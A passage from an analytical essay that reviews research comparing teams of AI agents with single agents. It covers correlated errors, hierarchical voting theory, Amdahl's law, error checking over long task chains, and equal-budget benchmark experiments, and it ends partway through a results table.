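Bertalanič and Fortuna ran teams of up to 30 agents, each a copy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Each agent answered a question alone and then revised its answer twice. Before each revision, it saw the other agents' answers in the "debate" condition and only its own in the "self-correction" condition. The table shows the fitted parameters and the effective size of a 30-agent team, measured from how varied the agents' final answers were.

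| Test | Condition | *c* | *β* | Effective size of 30 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Hard (difficult multiple-choice questions) | Debate | 0.85 | 0.00 | 1.12 |
| GPQA Diamond | Debate | 0.81 | 0.00 | 1.15 |
| GSM-Hard (arithmetic word problems) | Debate | 0.57 | 0.01 | 1.79 |
| GSM-Hard | Self-correction | 0.34 | 0.25 | 6.10 |

Even in the best of these cases, with *β* at 0.25, doubling the effective size takes about 16 times as many agents.

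The figure of 6.10 is too favorable to the self-correcting agents, because it counts different wrong answers as variety. When Bertalanič and Fortuna instead measured whether agents were right and wrong on the same questions, *β* was close to 0 in every condition, and the ceiling for self-correction on GSM-Hard was about 1.4. But low variety is not always bad. Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model that answered 87% of the MMLU-Hard questions correctly on its own, had a *c* of 1.00. Its copies agreed largely because they were right, which left little for a team to add.

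Much of the redundancy exists before the agents communicate. On MMLU-Hard, *c* was already 0.93 for the first, independent answers. Conversation added more redundancy on GSM-Hard, where it raised the agreement between pairs of agents from 0.51 to 0.78.

Mixing three model families helped somewhat. The fitted ceilings on effective size rose to between 1.8 and 2.9, but the measured effective size of 30 mixed agents was lower, at 1.34 on MMLU-Hard, 2.25 on GSM-Hard and 1.27 on GPQA. The fits therefore seem to overstate the gain from mixing families at 30 agents.

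The formula held up when tested on larger teams. With parameters fitted to teams of two, three and five, it predicted results for teams of seven to 30 with an average error of 5% to 12% across three model families. But every agent in these experiments had the same role and answered the same question without tools, so the measured ceilings apply to teams that repeat work and are weak evidence about teams that divide it. When sub-agents handle different parts of a task and every part must be right, correlated errors can make success more likely. If there are five parts and each has a 90% chance of being right, the whole task succeeds 59% of the time when errors are independent, but 90% of the time when the parts all succeed or fail together.

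### One strong agent or many

Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, ask when a fixed budget does more good spread over many agents than spent on one. Their main results concern yes-or-no questions. They measure an agent's edge over chance, which is twice its accuracy minus 1, so an agent that is right 60% of the time has an edge of 0.2. For an agent only slightly better than chance, they assume that the edge grows with computation *x* as

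edge ≈ constant × *x*^*a*

The many agents form a tree. At the bottom, each agent answers the question. Groups of *b* agents send their answers up to a node that takes a majority vote, groups of these nodes report to the next level, and so on to the top. Messages lose information, so only a fraction *γ* of the edge survives each transmission. With probability *ρ* a whole group shares one answer. One layer of the tree then multiplies a small edge by

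*α* = *γ* · [*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*) · *v*]

where *v* is the gain from an independent majority vote. For groups of five, *v* is 1.875.

If *α* is 1 or less, each layer weakens the signal, and a deep enough tree does no better than a coin toss. If *α* is greater than 1, the signal grows until it reaches a ceiling, which is below perfect accuracy whenever messages lose information. The sudden change between these two outcomes is the phase transition in the paper's title. With groups of five and *γ* = 0.6, it occurs at a correlation of about 0.24.

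A tree of agents can amplify the signal and still do worse than one agent with the same budget. With *N* agents at the bottom of the tree, its edge grows as *N*^*s*, where *s* = log *α* / log *b*. The tree can outperform a single agent only if *s* is greater than the single agent's exponent *a* and the budget is large enough to make up for the part used on communication. For example, *α* is 1.53 and *s* is 0.26 for groups of five with *γ* = 0.9 and *ρ* = 0.2. If *a* is 0.2, a tenfold budget multiplies the single agent's edge by 1.6 and the tree's by 1.8, so the tree pulls ahead. If *a* is 0.3, the single agent's edge doubles, and it is the better use of the budget. Liu and colleagues also prove that *s* can never exceed 0.5 in such a tree. A single agent with an exponent of 0.5 or higher therefore always makes better use of extra computation, as long as it is still far from its maximum accuracy.

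Bertalanič and Fortuna measured a correlation above 0.9 between agents being right in their independent first answers on MMLU-Hard and GPQA. With *ρ* = 0.92 and *γ* = 0.9, *α* is 0.96, and the tree collapses. Even with perfect messages, *s* would be only about 0.04. A tree of identical agents voting on the same question is therefore unlikely to match the early returns to longer thinking. On Ord's reading of the o1 chart, a hundredfold increase in thinking raised accuracy about fourfold, an exponent of roughly 0.3. The comparison is loose, because competition problems are not yes-or-no questions and o1's scores lay well outside the range where the approximation holds.

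Liu and colleagues still give one clear reason to use a hierarchy, which is that a lead agent's context window is limited. A lead with a window of *W* tokens can read at most *W*/*m* reports of *m* tokens each. With a window of 1 million tokens and reports of 20,000, that is 50 sub-agents. If each of those 50 leads 50 more, the team can have 2,500 agents at the lowest level without overfilling any window. Without a limit on context, a lead that reads every report itself does at least as well as any hierarchy, because summarising can only lose information. Passing a result along a line of agents that add nothing new is worse still. If 90% of the edge survives each handover, 35% is left after ten.

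The evidence for this theory is thin. Liu and colleagues simulated trees with 10 and 30 layers, and the results matched the formula, but the simulated agents followed the theory's assumptions. The match confirms the algebra but doesn't show whether language models behave this way. Liu and colleagues also cite Kim and colleagues' results on strong single agents, which agree with the theory only in the general pattern. Applying the theory to actual teams would require measuring *γ*, *ρ* and *a*. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that agents sending richer messages than a single vote might not be subject to the limit of 0.5.

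### Working at the same time

The time a team saves depends on how much of the work has to happen in sequence. If a fraction *f* of the work is divisible and *n* agents share it equally, the job gets faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*)

This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists first used for programs running on several processors. With *f* = 0.9, ten agents are about 5.3 times as fast as one, and a hundred are 9.2 times as fast. The speedup cannot exceed ten times with any number of agents, because the tenth of the work that cannot be divided takes as long as before.

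The formula ignores the time spent on coordination. If the lead agent spends 1% of the original working time briefing each sub-agent and reading its report, ten agents are only 3.4 times as fast as one. Fifty agents are only 1.6 times as fast, because the lead spends half the original time managing them. *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2025) studies this trade-off formally. It derives bounds on the number of agents a task requires, the communication they need and the speed-up they can achieve, and identifies conditions under which communication provably helps.

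Epoch AI quotes Anthropic's statement that running tools in parallel cut research time "by up to 90%" on complex queries. A 90% cut is a tenfold speed-up, and by Amdahl's law, more than 90% of the work in the queries that reached it must have been divisible.

The formula treats the quality of the result as unchanged, so a faster team is not necessarily a more capable one. If one agent would produce a wrong answer after ten hours, a team may produce the same wrong answer after two. Saving time raises capability only where a deadline would otherwise cut the work short, or where the user uses the saved time for further attempts or checks, which have their own limits. Epoch AI mentions that faster agents could also raise capability more slowly and indirectly, by letting developers test more changes to their models and so develop better ones sooner.

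### Long chains and checking

Errors accumulate over long tasks. If each of *W* steps has a small probability *ε* of going wrong and one mistake ruins the result, the chance of success is about *e*^(−*εW*). With *ε* = 0.01, that chance is 37% for 100 steps and 0.005% for 1,000.

Tu (2026) argues in *Structured Test-Time Scaling* that a hierarchy can avoid this collapse by shortening the longest chain of dependent steps. A lead agent divides the task in two, each half is divided the same way, and after ten levels there are about 1,000 pieces, each no more than about ten divisions away from the original instructions. The longest chain therefore grows roughly with the logarithm of *W* rather than with *W* itself. If each division has a 1% chance of distorting the user's intent, that intent survives ten divisions about 90% of the time.

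Even with a short chain of instructions, all 1,000 pieces have to be right, and at an error rate of 1% about ten of them will be wrong. Tu therefore treats the distortion of instructions across levels and errors in individual pieces as separate ways to fail, and relies on checking to deal with the latter. If checks reduce undetected errors to one in 10,000 pieces, all 1,000 are right about 90% of the time. Assuming for simplicity that all the chains of instructions survive or fail together, the whole task then succeeds about 82% of the time.

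Anchan and Sen give a formula for a single check. Let *e* be the chance that a step is wrong and *q* the chance that the checker notices. If a detected error leads to one new attempt that is as reliable as the first, the remaining error rate is

*e*(1 − *q*) + *q* · *e*²

With *e* = 5% and *q* = 80%, the error rate per step falls to 1.2%, and the chance of getting all of 100 steps right rises from 0.6% to 30%. Repeated checks can catch many more errors if their mistakes are independent. Three checks that each miss a fifth of the errors would together miss fewer than one in 100. To keep the overall chance of success steady, the number of checks per step therefore needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

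A checker that runs on the same model may have the same blind spots as the agent it checks. If half of the errors fall in those blind spots, *q* drops from 80% to 40%, and the chance of completing 100 steps falls from 30% to 4%. The formula also assumes that the checker never replaces correct work with something wrong.

A separate checker might repeat fewer of an agent's errors than the agent would when reviewing its own work, because the checker starts with a fresh context. Anchan and Sen call this hypothesis plausible but not established. They propose to test it by running the same checking prompt on the same outputs, once in a fresh context and once inside the original run. The case for software tests and proof checkers is stronger, because they supply evidence from outside the model.

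The most striking success for division and checking is a system by Meyerson and colleagues, which Anchan and Sen describe. It took a million steps to solve a Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which a player moves disks between pegs, and made no errors. Each agent made one move, and several agents voted on it. For a run that long to succeed, both the error rate after voting and the loss at each handoff must be around one in a million or lower. The handoffs lost almost nothing because each agent received the exact position of every disk. Few office or research tasks have a state that fits so completely into a short message.

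Tu's wider claims have less direct support. *Ingest*, a set of reading notes on Tu's post, describes it as a synthesis of existing results with no new experiments. Tu compares existing systems with the framework and finds that none makes full use of shorter chains, separate contexts and independent checking together, so the combined benefit is still a prediction. The benefit also requires a task that can be divided into a tree of subtasks. If each step needs the result of the one before, a 1,000-step task still has a chain of 1,000 steps, however many agents work on it.

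### How much work is divisible

All these gains depend on finding parts of a task that agents can do separately. Epoch AI calls the share of tasks with this structure "an open problem". Ho and Denain nevertheless believed, without offering a measurement, that most economically relevant tasks can be divided into parts that need little shared context. Their main reason was that sub-agents can exchange relevant information from time to time, so they do not have to be completely independent.

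Even if they are right about most tasks, a task with many separate pieces may still include a lot of work that can't be divided. If 60% of the work in a typical task can run in parallel, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to 2.5 times.

A task may also be easy to divide for one purpose and hard to divide for another. In Anchan and Sen's experiment, agents could not work on the ledger's steps at the same time without knowing the running balance, and some entries reverse a transaction from up to 12 steps earlier. Passing the work to fresh agents still improved accuracy, because a short note could include the balance and the amounts that later entries would need. By contrast, several agents can read different sheets of a shared spreadsheet at once, but they may overwrite each other's changes when they edit it. Epoch AI expects such conflicts to spread from programming to other kinds of computer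 work.

How well a task divides therefore depends partly on how much information must pass between its parts and how well agents can pass it on. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM* (2025), as Anchan and Sen summarise it, identifies three sources of error when a long text is divided: links between the parts, the model's confusion, which grows with the length of each part, and the combining of results. Smaller parts reduce the confusion but cut more of the links. Dividing is worthwhile when confusion grows quickly with length and the links are few.

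Better summaries could make more work divisible, while models that handle long contexts well would reduce the need to divide it. Researchers could measure the first effect by giving an agent the same part of a job twice, once with the full history and once with only a summary, and comparing the error rates after adjusting for context length. Anchan and Sen did this for one artificial ledger task, but an estimate for the economy would need the same measurement on a broad sample of real jobs.

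## Experiments that give one agent and a team the same budget

Between December 2025 and May 2026, four research groups tried to separate the effect of teamwork from that of extra computation by giving one agent and a team the same budget. Their results conflict. Tran and Kiela found that single agents matched or beat teams, while Wunderlich and colleagues found teams more efficient. Kim and colleagues measured effects ranging from an 81% gain to a 70% loss, depending mostly on the task. In *WybeCoder*, Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues (2026) found that single agents solved more problems than teams with three of the four models compared, although a team could make use of far more computation in one run.

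### What an equal budget holds equal

A team may lose to a single agent under one kind of budget and beat it under another, because the resource being limited determines how many model calls the team can make. Suppose a single agent makes 40 calls, each of which adds 1,000 tokens to its context, and a team of four agents gets the same budget. If the budget limits calls, each member can make ten, for a total of 40. If it limits the tokens the agents read, each member can make nearly 20, for a total of almost 80, because every call rereads the agent's context and the members' contexts stay shorter. If it limits elapsed time and the members work in parallel, each can make 40, for a total of 160.

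Tran and Kiela measured the budget in thinking tokens, which include only what agents write while reasoning, not prompts or final answers. Because this measure doesn't count what agents read, it favours the single agent on long tasks, where that agent rereads text, and favours a team when all its members must read the same long document.

| Study | Resource held equal | What still differed |
|---|---|---|
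| Kim and colleagues | Reasoning steps and reasoning tokens, by their account | Teams took 1.6 to 6.2 times as many turns |
| Tran and Kiela | Upper limit on thinking tokens | Tokens actually used, and text read |
| Wunderlich and colleagues | Estimated processing time | Elapsed time |
| Gloeckle and colleagues | Number of model calls | Length of each call, and elapsed time |

Kim and colleagues' budgets are the hardest to interpret. They write that they matched the maximum number of reasoning steps and the total reasoning tokens, which averaged 4,800 per attempt. But their published settings allow a single agent 10 steps, a decentralized team 27 and a centralized team 45. Single agents and centralized teams succeeded about equally often (46.6% and 46.3%), but single agents had about three times as many successes per token, so the centralized teams apparently used about three times as many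 tokens. The extra computation makes the centralized teams' losses more convincing, but it may also account for some of their gains.

### Tasks that divide and tasks that do not

The first version of Kim and colleagues' study, from December 2025, tested nine models in five arrangements on four benchmarks, or 180 configurations in all. One arrangement was a single agent, and the other four were the independent, centralized, decentralized and hybrid teams described earlier, which normally had three working agents. Teams scored up to 80.9% higher than the single agent on financial analysis and 39% to 70% lower on sequential planning.

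Kim and colleagues published the final version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. It adds two programming benchmarks, bringing the total to 260 configurations. The models range from small ones such as GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table shows average success rates across models for three of the arrangements.

| Benchmark | Tasks | One agent | Independent team | Centralized team |
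|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (analysts' questions) | 50 | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 100 | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 100 | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| PlanCraft (making items in the game Minecraft) | 100 | 57% | 17% | 28% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software issues) | 20 | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 20 | 34% | 35% | 28% |

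The headline percentages are relative changes. On financial analysis, a lead with sub-agents raised the success rate by 28 percentage points, from 34.9% to 63.1%. Independent teams, whose agents don't coordinate and whose outputs the software joins together, gained about 20 points. By the arithmetic introduced earlier, coordination accounts for at most about 8 of the 28 points.

The agents' records show why financial analysis and planning gave such different results. For a financial question, a lead could assign regulatory news, company filings and operations to separate agents. A single agent searched these sources one at a time and in less depth. To make a diorite wall in Minecraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the blocks into place and crafts the wall. A centralized team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Looking up the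 recipe takes one step and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the crafting agent did useful work.

The experiment's design probably made this loss larger. Kim and colleagues fixed the arrangement of agents in advance, but a lead agent that was free to do the whole job itself could have avoided most of the waste. They also used the same prompts in every arrangement, without tuning them for teams.

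They report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2-fold and centralized teams 4.4-fold. These figures estimate the extra work that errors caused in the agents' records, not the increase in failed tasks. Independent teams failed 63% of tasks on average, compared with 53% for single agents, which is about 1.2 times as high.

The study provides little evidence about large teams. Kim and colleagues tried up to nine agents with two Gemini models. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while centralized teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro gained less and less as they grew beyond five. The researchers also fitted a formula in which the number of turns grows faster than the number of agents, reaching 157 turns for ten agents, compared with 7 for one. They fitted it to teams of a few agents, so it is a weak guide to larger ones.

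### Whether stronger models still gain

Kim and colleagues derived their 45% threshold, above which more agents seldom help, from an equation that predicts the success rate. Its inputs are the model's general ability, the number of tools, the single agent's score and several measures of coordination. One term multiplies the single agent's score by the logarithm of one plus the number of agents. This term has a negative coefficient, so adding agents helps less as the single agent's score rises, and the benefit reaches zero at about 45%.

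Kim and colleagues report in the journal version that the threshold correctly predicted whether teams would help for 15 of the 16 pairs of model and benchmark (94%) on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. However, each score rests on only 20 tasks and has an uncertainty of about 20 points either way. There are also exceptions on the other benchmarks. On Workbench, for example, a single agent scored 62.9%, well above the threshold, but a decentralized team scored 66.4%.

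The statistical support is also weaker than it first appears. The 260 configurations come from only six benchmarks, so they are far from independent. When Kim and colleagues corrected for this, the p-value of the term behind the threshold rose from 0.004 to 0.105, so it was no longer statistically significant. The single agent's score remained significant by itself, which they count as confirmation, but this mainly shows that tasks that are easy for one agent are also easy for a team.

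The equation's fit weakened when the study grew from four benchmarks to six. Its R² is now 0.373, so it accounts for about 37% of the variation in success rates among configurations left out of the fitting. A simpler equation that uses only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the measures of coordination add almost nothing to the prediction.

The equation does better at choosing an arrangement for a familiar benchmark. It picked the best one for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for a random choice. But it wrongly predicted that a hybrid team would do best at web research with each of three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash.

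Those three models all have the same score on the index of general ability that Kim and colleagues used. GPT-5.2 scored 45% as a single agent and 48% in its best team. Gemini 3.0 Pro went from 36% to 50%, and Gemini 3.0 Flash from 34% to 48%. The gain depended on how well a single agent already did the task, and general ability did not predict the gain well.

If this pattern holds, better models will make teams unnecessary for today's tasks, but people will also give those models harder tasks on which one agent often fails. Teams don't always help on such tasks. On Terminal-Bench, single agents succeeded only 34% of the time, and a lead agent with sub-agents did worse.

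### Short questions

Tran and Kiela removed tools and long documents from the comparison. They took questions from FRAMES and the four-step part of MuSiQue, and tested Qwen3-30B-A3B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro with limits of 100 to 10,000 thinking tokens per question.

The single agent could use the whole allowance in one call. Each of the five team designs split it among several:

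- In the sequential team, a planner divides the question into ordered steps, and each agent passes its result to the next.
- In the parallel team, a planner divides the question into independent parts for separate agents.
- In the team with roles, two agents try to answer, another collects facts and another looks for pitfalls.
- In the debate, two agents answer separately and then criticise each other's answers.
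- In the ensemble, several agents answer separately and a judge picks one answer.

In every design except the ensemble, another agent assembles or chooses the final answer. The table gives average accuracy across models and question sets.

| Limit on thinking tokens | One agent | Sequential | Parallel parts | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
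| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 39.6% | 41.7% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.3% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

Most teams outscored single agents when the limit was 100 thinking tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. Some of their advantage came from exceeding the limit. On FRAMES, the sequential team of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 65.4% and a single agent scored 36.8%, but Google's software reported 281 thinking tokens for the team and 84 for the single agent. Google treats the limit as a guide for the model, so researchers can match the number of tokens they request but not the number used.

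At higher limits single agents did better, but their lead over teams almost disappeared by 10,000 tokens. The number of tokens actually used suggests that teams would not win even with larger budgets. On MuSiQue with a limit of 10,000, the single Qwen3 agent scored 27.1% using 1,462 thinking tokens, the ensemble scored 24.5% using 6,230, and the team with roles scored 24.2% using 5,785. This is strong evidence against those teams on those questions, but weaker evidence about large budgets, because the single agent stopped so early. The teams would have faced a harder test if the single agent had spent its remaining 8,500 tokens on further attempts and a vote.

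A better prompt for the single agent can also remove an apparent benefit of teamwork. On MuSiQue with a limit of 5,000 tokens, a debate between copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 47.0%, and an ordinary single agent scored 41.9%. When Tran and Kiela asked the single agent to consider several interpretations of each question before answering, it scored 45.5%, which is too close to the debate's score for the experiment to show which method is better.

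In the paper's analysis of mistakes, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash with a limit of 1,000 tokens, the single agent correctly answered 124 questions that the sequential team got wrong, and the team correctly answered 72 that the single agent got wrong. The team wrote about twice as much reasoning and covered about twice as many people, places and other entities. This sometimes led it to an answer that never came up in the single agent's reasoning. More often, the team drifted from the question, and in 23 cases the correct answer appeared in its reasoning but not in its final response.

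Tran and Kiela also tested their prediction that teams do better when a single agent uses its context poorly. They damaged Qwen3's reasoning before it answered. With 30% of the tokens replaced by random ones, the single agent scored 24.3% and the sequential team 21.7%. With 70% replaced, the team scored 22.5% and the single agent 20.0%. But when they added up to 30 irrelevant sentences, the single agent stayed ahead. The results support the prediction only under severe damage. Random tokens in about a thousand tokens of reasoning are also a poor substitute for a context window filled by days of work.

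Wunderlich and colleagues also used short questions, in multiple-choice form, but their teams scored higher than a single agent. In their tests of Llama 3.1, debate among four agents scored 70.0%, compared with 68.7% for the ten-sample vote described earlier. The best result, 71.4%, came from mixture-of-agents. In this design, five copies of the model answer the question, then each copy reads all five answers and writes a new one. The copies repeat the reading and rewriting once, and a final call combines their answers, for 16 calls in total.

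This design kept improving after voting had levelled off. A smaller version, with three copies and two layers, reached 70.1%. Wunderlich and colleagues recommend using one more copy than layers. They also found that about five times the computation of one attempt gives most of the available gain. Voting is better below about three times the computation of one attempt.

The 2.7-point advantage over voting is uncertain. Each score has a margin of error of about 3 points, and the researchers chose the best of many configurations on the same questions they used to compare them, which tends to inflate the winner's score. Similar patterns on a second benchmark and with a smaller model make the result more credible but don't establish how large the advantage is.

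The advantage also depends on measuring the budget by estimated processing time, which includes the time needed to load the model's weights from memory repeatedly as it writes. By the formulas behind this estimate, writing a token takes about 12.5 times as long as reading one. Mixture-of-agents involves a lot of reading, because the copies read one another's answers. If the budget had counted all tokens equally, the design would have used more of it relative to voting.

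The study's gain of about 9 points on hard questions, reported earlier, is an average over all the methods, including voting and self-criticism by a single agent, so it doesn't show that teams use computation better.

### Continuing one run or starting another

Gloeckle and colleagues tested a team that does divide its work. Each task was to write a program in Lean, a programming language that can check proofs, and prove that the program meets a specification. They used 189 problems from the Verina benchmark and 161 adapted from the Clever benchmark.

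The single agent writes a program with a proof, reads Lean's error messages and tries again, for up to 32 turns. In the team, one agent writes the program, and the software extracts the separate statements that need proof. An automatic solver proves some of them, and prover agents work on the others in parallel. If a prover decides its statement can't be proved, it requests a change to the program. After the change, the team keeps any earlier proofs that still apply.

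| Model | Verina, single agents | Verina, team | Clever, single agents | Clever, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64.6% | 57.7% | 53.8% | 46.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.6% | 57.7% | 32.8% | 34.2% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 63.3% | 51.9% | 59.6% | 41.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 74.1% | 66.7% | 62.1% | 57.8% |

A single agent counted as solving a problem if any of its 16 independent attempts succeeded, so it had up to 512 turns in total. The team could use up to 128 agents with eight turns each, or 1,024 turns. Three of the four models did worse in the team despite the higher limit. Gemini 3 Pro, which had the lowest single-agent score on both benchmarks, did slightly better.

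The same system gave a more favourable result for teams when Gloeckle and colleagues tested whether additional calls were better used to continue a run or to start a new one from scratch. On Clever, continuing was better up to about 22 calls for a single GPT-5 agent and up to about 1,200 for a team. These figures compare continuing with restarting, so they don't mean that a team overtakes a single agent at 1,200 calls.

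That difference matters for whether performance can keep rising over several tenfold increases in spending. A team can save completed proofs and direct new calls to the remaining ones, while a second copy must start again. But a team needs more calls to try a whole program once, because it starts provers for many statements. This alone would move its crossover to a higher number of calls. The measurement compares one copy with two, using one model on one benchmark.

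The system also shows how a team can spend more money to finish sooner. If eight provers try the same statement at once, the answer arrives quickly, but seven of them may be unnecessary. Running them one after another avoids that waste but takes longer. Gloeckle and colleagues found a good compromise, which was to start one prover, then another, then two, and finally four, stopping as soon as one succeeded. This took close to as few calls as running the provers one at a time, and close to as little time as running all eight at once.

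The largest example was Heapsort, a standard method for sorting a list. Models had failed to prove the whole program, so people divided the problem into three routines and wrote a specification for each. The team of agents, using Claude 4.5 Opus, then completed the program and its proofs with 357 sub-agents. With the same help, the team proved only two of the three routines for each of two other sorting methods, Quicksort and Mergesort.

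### Why the results differ

These tasks required a single agent to keep little in context. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, a single agent averaged seven turns. Tran and Kiela's single agents averaged at most about 3,000 thinking tokens per question, and Wunderlich and colleagues' questions were multiple-choice. The theoretical reasons to expect teams to overtake a single agent at long context lengths therefore hardly apply.

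Financial analysis still benefited from teams, so a full context window isn't the only reason to use them. A broader search helped answer those questions, and several agents could search at the same time. In PlanCraft, each step changed what the next agent needed to do. Centralized teams gained 28 points on financial analysis and lost 29 on PlanCraft. Because both results come from the same study, with largely the same models and arrangements, they are better evidence that divisible work matters than any comparison between studies.

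Lean can confirm each part of a proof, which lets a team save partial progress. But the single agent used Lean too, and with most models it solved more problems than the team. Reliable checks improve both approaches. They give a team an advantage mainly when it can verify parts separately and reuse them after the plan changes.

Differences in model strength may partly explain why Tran and Kiela's results conflict with those of Wunderlich and colleagues. Llama 3.1 isn't a reasoning model, so reading other answers may have let it reconsider its own, which a reasoning model can do while thinking. The single-agent baselines also differed. Tran and Kiela tested longer thinking without a majority vote, while Wunderlich and colleagues tested voting with a model that couldn't think productively for long. A strong reasoning model that used both longer thinking and voting would be harder for either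 group's teams to beat.

The teams also have very different designs. In Wunderlich and colleagues' experiments, every agent answered the whole question, so their positive result is weak evidence about delegation. Tran and Kiela's parallel team is closer to delegation, and at 10,000 tokens it did worse than the debate, the ensemble and the team with roles. Gloeckle and colleagues abandoned an earlier design in which agents worked on one shared file, because it did worse than both systems they later compared. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports another case in which two models working together did worse than one.

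In two of the studies, a team's performance depended more on the strength of its sub-agents than on the strength of the model that led them or combined their answers. When Wunderlich and colleagues replaced the model that combines the final answers with a much smaller one, accuracy fell only from 71.4% to 69.6%. When they replaced the models that propose answers, it fell to 52.9%. In Kim and colleagues' web research tests, weak leads with strong sub-agents did better than strong leads with weak sub-agents for all three model families. A user who chooses cheap sub-agents may therefore lose much of a team's benefit.

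### What short benchmarks cannot show about long work

Kim and colleagues' financial questions would take an expert about 15 to 30 minutes. A project lasting several days creates problems that rarely appear in such tests. Early decisions can prove wrong after other agents have built on them, instructions can change, and a sub-agent may need a detail that the lead left out of a report the day before. Coordination could then use much more of the team's budget. But a single agent would also have to remember or reconstruct everything that happened, so a team's loss on short tasks doesn't show that it would lose on long ones.

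Short tests may also make teams look better than they would on longer projects. A benchmark usually supplies a clear goal and endpoint. On a longer project, someone must notice when the original division of work was wrong and make a new one. The Heapsort experiment is the closest of these tests to a large project, but people made its most important division of work in advance.

Equal budgets are harder to arrange for long tasks. Tran and Kiela's single agents stopped thinking well short of their limit, and an agent on a larger project may also treat the job as finished long before it has used a team's budget. A fair test would use the rest of the budget for checks or new attempts and keep the best result. The single agent should also be able to clear its context and keep notes, since otherwise the team might win only because the single agent lacked a simple memory aid.

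The cost of repetition is another obstacle. Kim and colleagues used only 20 tasks from each programming benchmark because of this cost, which left uncertainties of about 20 points either way. A test with hundreds of multi-day projects, each run by one agent and by several kinds of team, would cost far more. Researchers could use fewer projects if they scored progress at regular intervals, which Gloeckle and colleagues could do by counting completed proofs. For most other work, researchers would first need a reliable way to measure partial progress.

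## Experiments in which the team spends more

Equal-budget tests isolate the effect of teamwork, but they don't address how to spend more when one agent's work isn't good enough, a choice that users often face. A user can pay for a team, raise the agent's reasoning effort, run it again or switch to a better model. An experiment in which the team spends more can inform that choice if it also measures what the same money would have achieved when spent on the alternatives, but few experiments do.

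### Anthropic's research system of 2025

In June 2025 Anthropic reported that a team of agents had outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on the company's internal test of research tasks. The single agent and the team's lead both ran on Claude Opus 4, while the sub-agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model. The lead started three to five sub-agents at once, and each searched the web and returned a condensed report.

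The 90.2% is a relative gain, so it could mean a rise from 20% to 38% or from 50% to 95%. If Anthropic scored the test as a percentage, the single agent can't have scored above about 53%.

Anthropic's teams typically used nearly four times as many tokens as its single agents, and about 15 times as many as a chat. The 90.2% gain therefore combines the effects of coordination and of using more tokens. To separate them, Anthropic would have had to run the single agent several times within the team's total token budget and combine the answers.

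Anthropic analysed results on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web, and found that token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised the figure to 95%.

Token use explains 80% of the variance in performance in Anthropic's data, where variance is the average squared distance of the results from their mean. The correlation between token use and performance is therefore about 0.9 (√0.8 = 0.89). This close relationship is a reason to doubt that the arrangement of the agents mattered much in itself.

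The share of variance that token use explains depends partly on how widely token use varied, so it doesn't measure how much extra tokens raise the score. If each tenfold increase in tokens adds 10 points, runs that range from 10,000 to 10 million tokens will differ by up to 30 points because of token use, which could easily outweigh every other influence. At the same rate, runs that range from 1 million to 2 million tokens will differ by only up to 3 points because of token use, and other influences may dominate.

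A correlation doesn't prove that the tokens caused the success, either. An agent may keep searching because it has found a promising lead, and the systems that used the most tokens may also have had better prompts. Early versions of Anthropic's system sometimes wasted tokens by starting 50 sub-agents for a simple question or searching endlessly for sources that didn't exist.

Anthropic took the 80% as support for its design, because separate context windows let a system use more tokens. But the figure supports the design only if a single agent had no good way to use those extra tokens. At the time, the system cut off any context longer than 200,000 tokens, so the lead agent had to save its plan in a separate memory to avoid losing it. Several fresh runs of the single agent would also have avoided this limit. Using a better model was another option, and Anthropic found that moving from Claude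 Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 gave a larger performance gain than doubling the token budget on Sonnet 3.7.

### Fifty web applications

Sixteen months later, Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared teams to ordinary single agents and to single agents that thought for longer. Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, used its own benchmark, Vibe Code Bench, in which an agent must build a complete web application from a written specification. Other AI agents then test the application's functions by clicking through them in a browser. The score is the share of tests passed, averaged over 50 applications.

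The work of building an application divides naturally into a database, a user interface, software that connects the two, and a setup for running the application on a server. But these pieces must fit together, and any mismatch between them lowers the score.

Vals AI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at medium and maximum reasoning effort. In the teams, the lead could run up to five sub-agents at once, and the sub-agents couldn't start others. Both leads received the same short instruction to split the work into independent parts, delegate each one, and combine and check the results. Each set-up built every application once. Each pair of figures in the table gives the single agent's result first and the team's second.

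| Model and effort | Score | Difference in points (95% interval) | Mean cost per application | Median time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | 77.6% / 84.9% | +7.3 (+2.3 to +12.4) | $1.22 / $3.07 | 12.4 / 11.9 |
| GPT-6 Sol, maximum | 89.0% / 90.4% | +1.4 (−1.7 to +4.5) | $4.82 / $8.54 | 38.4 / 27.6 |
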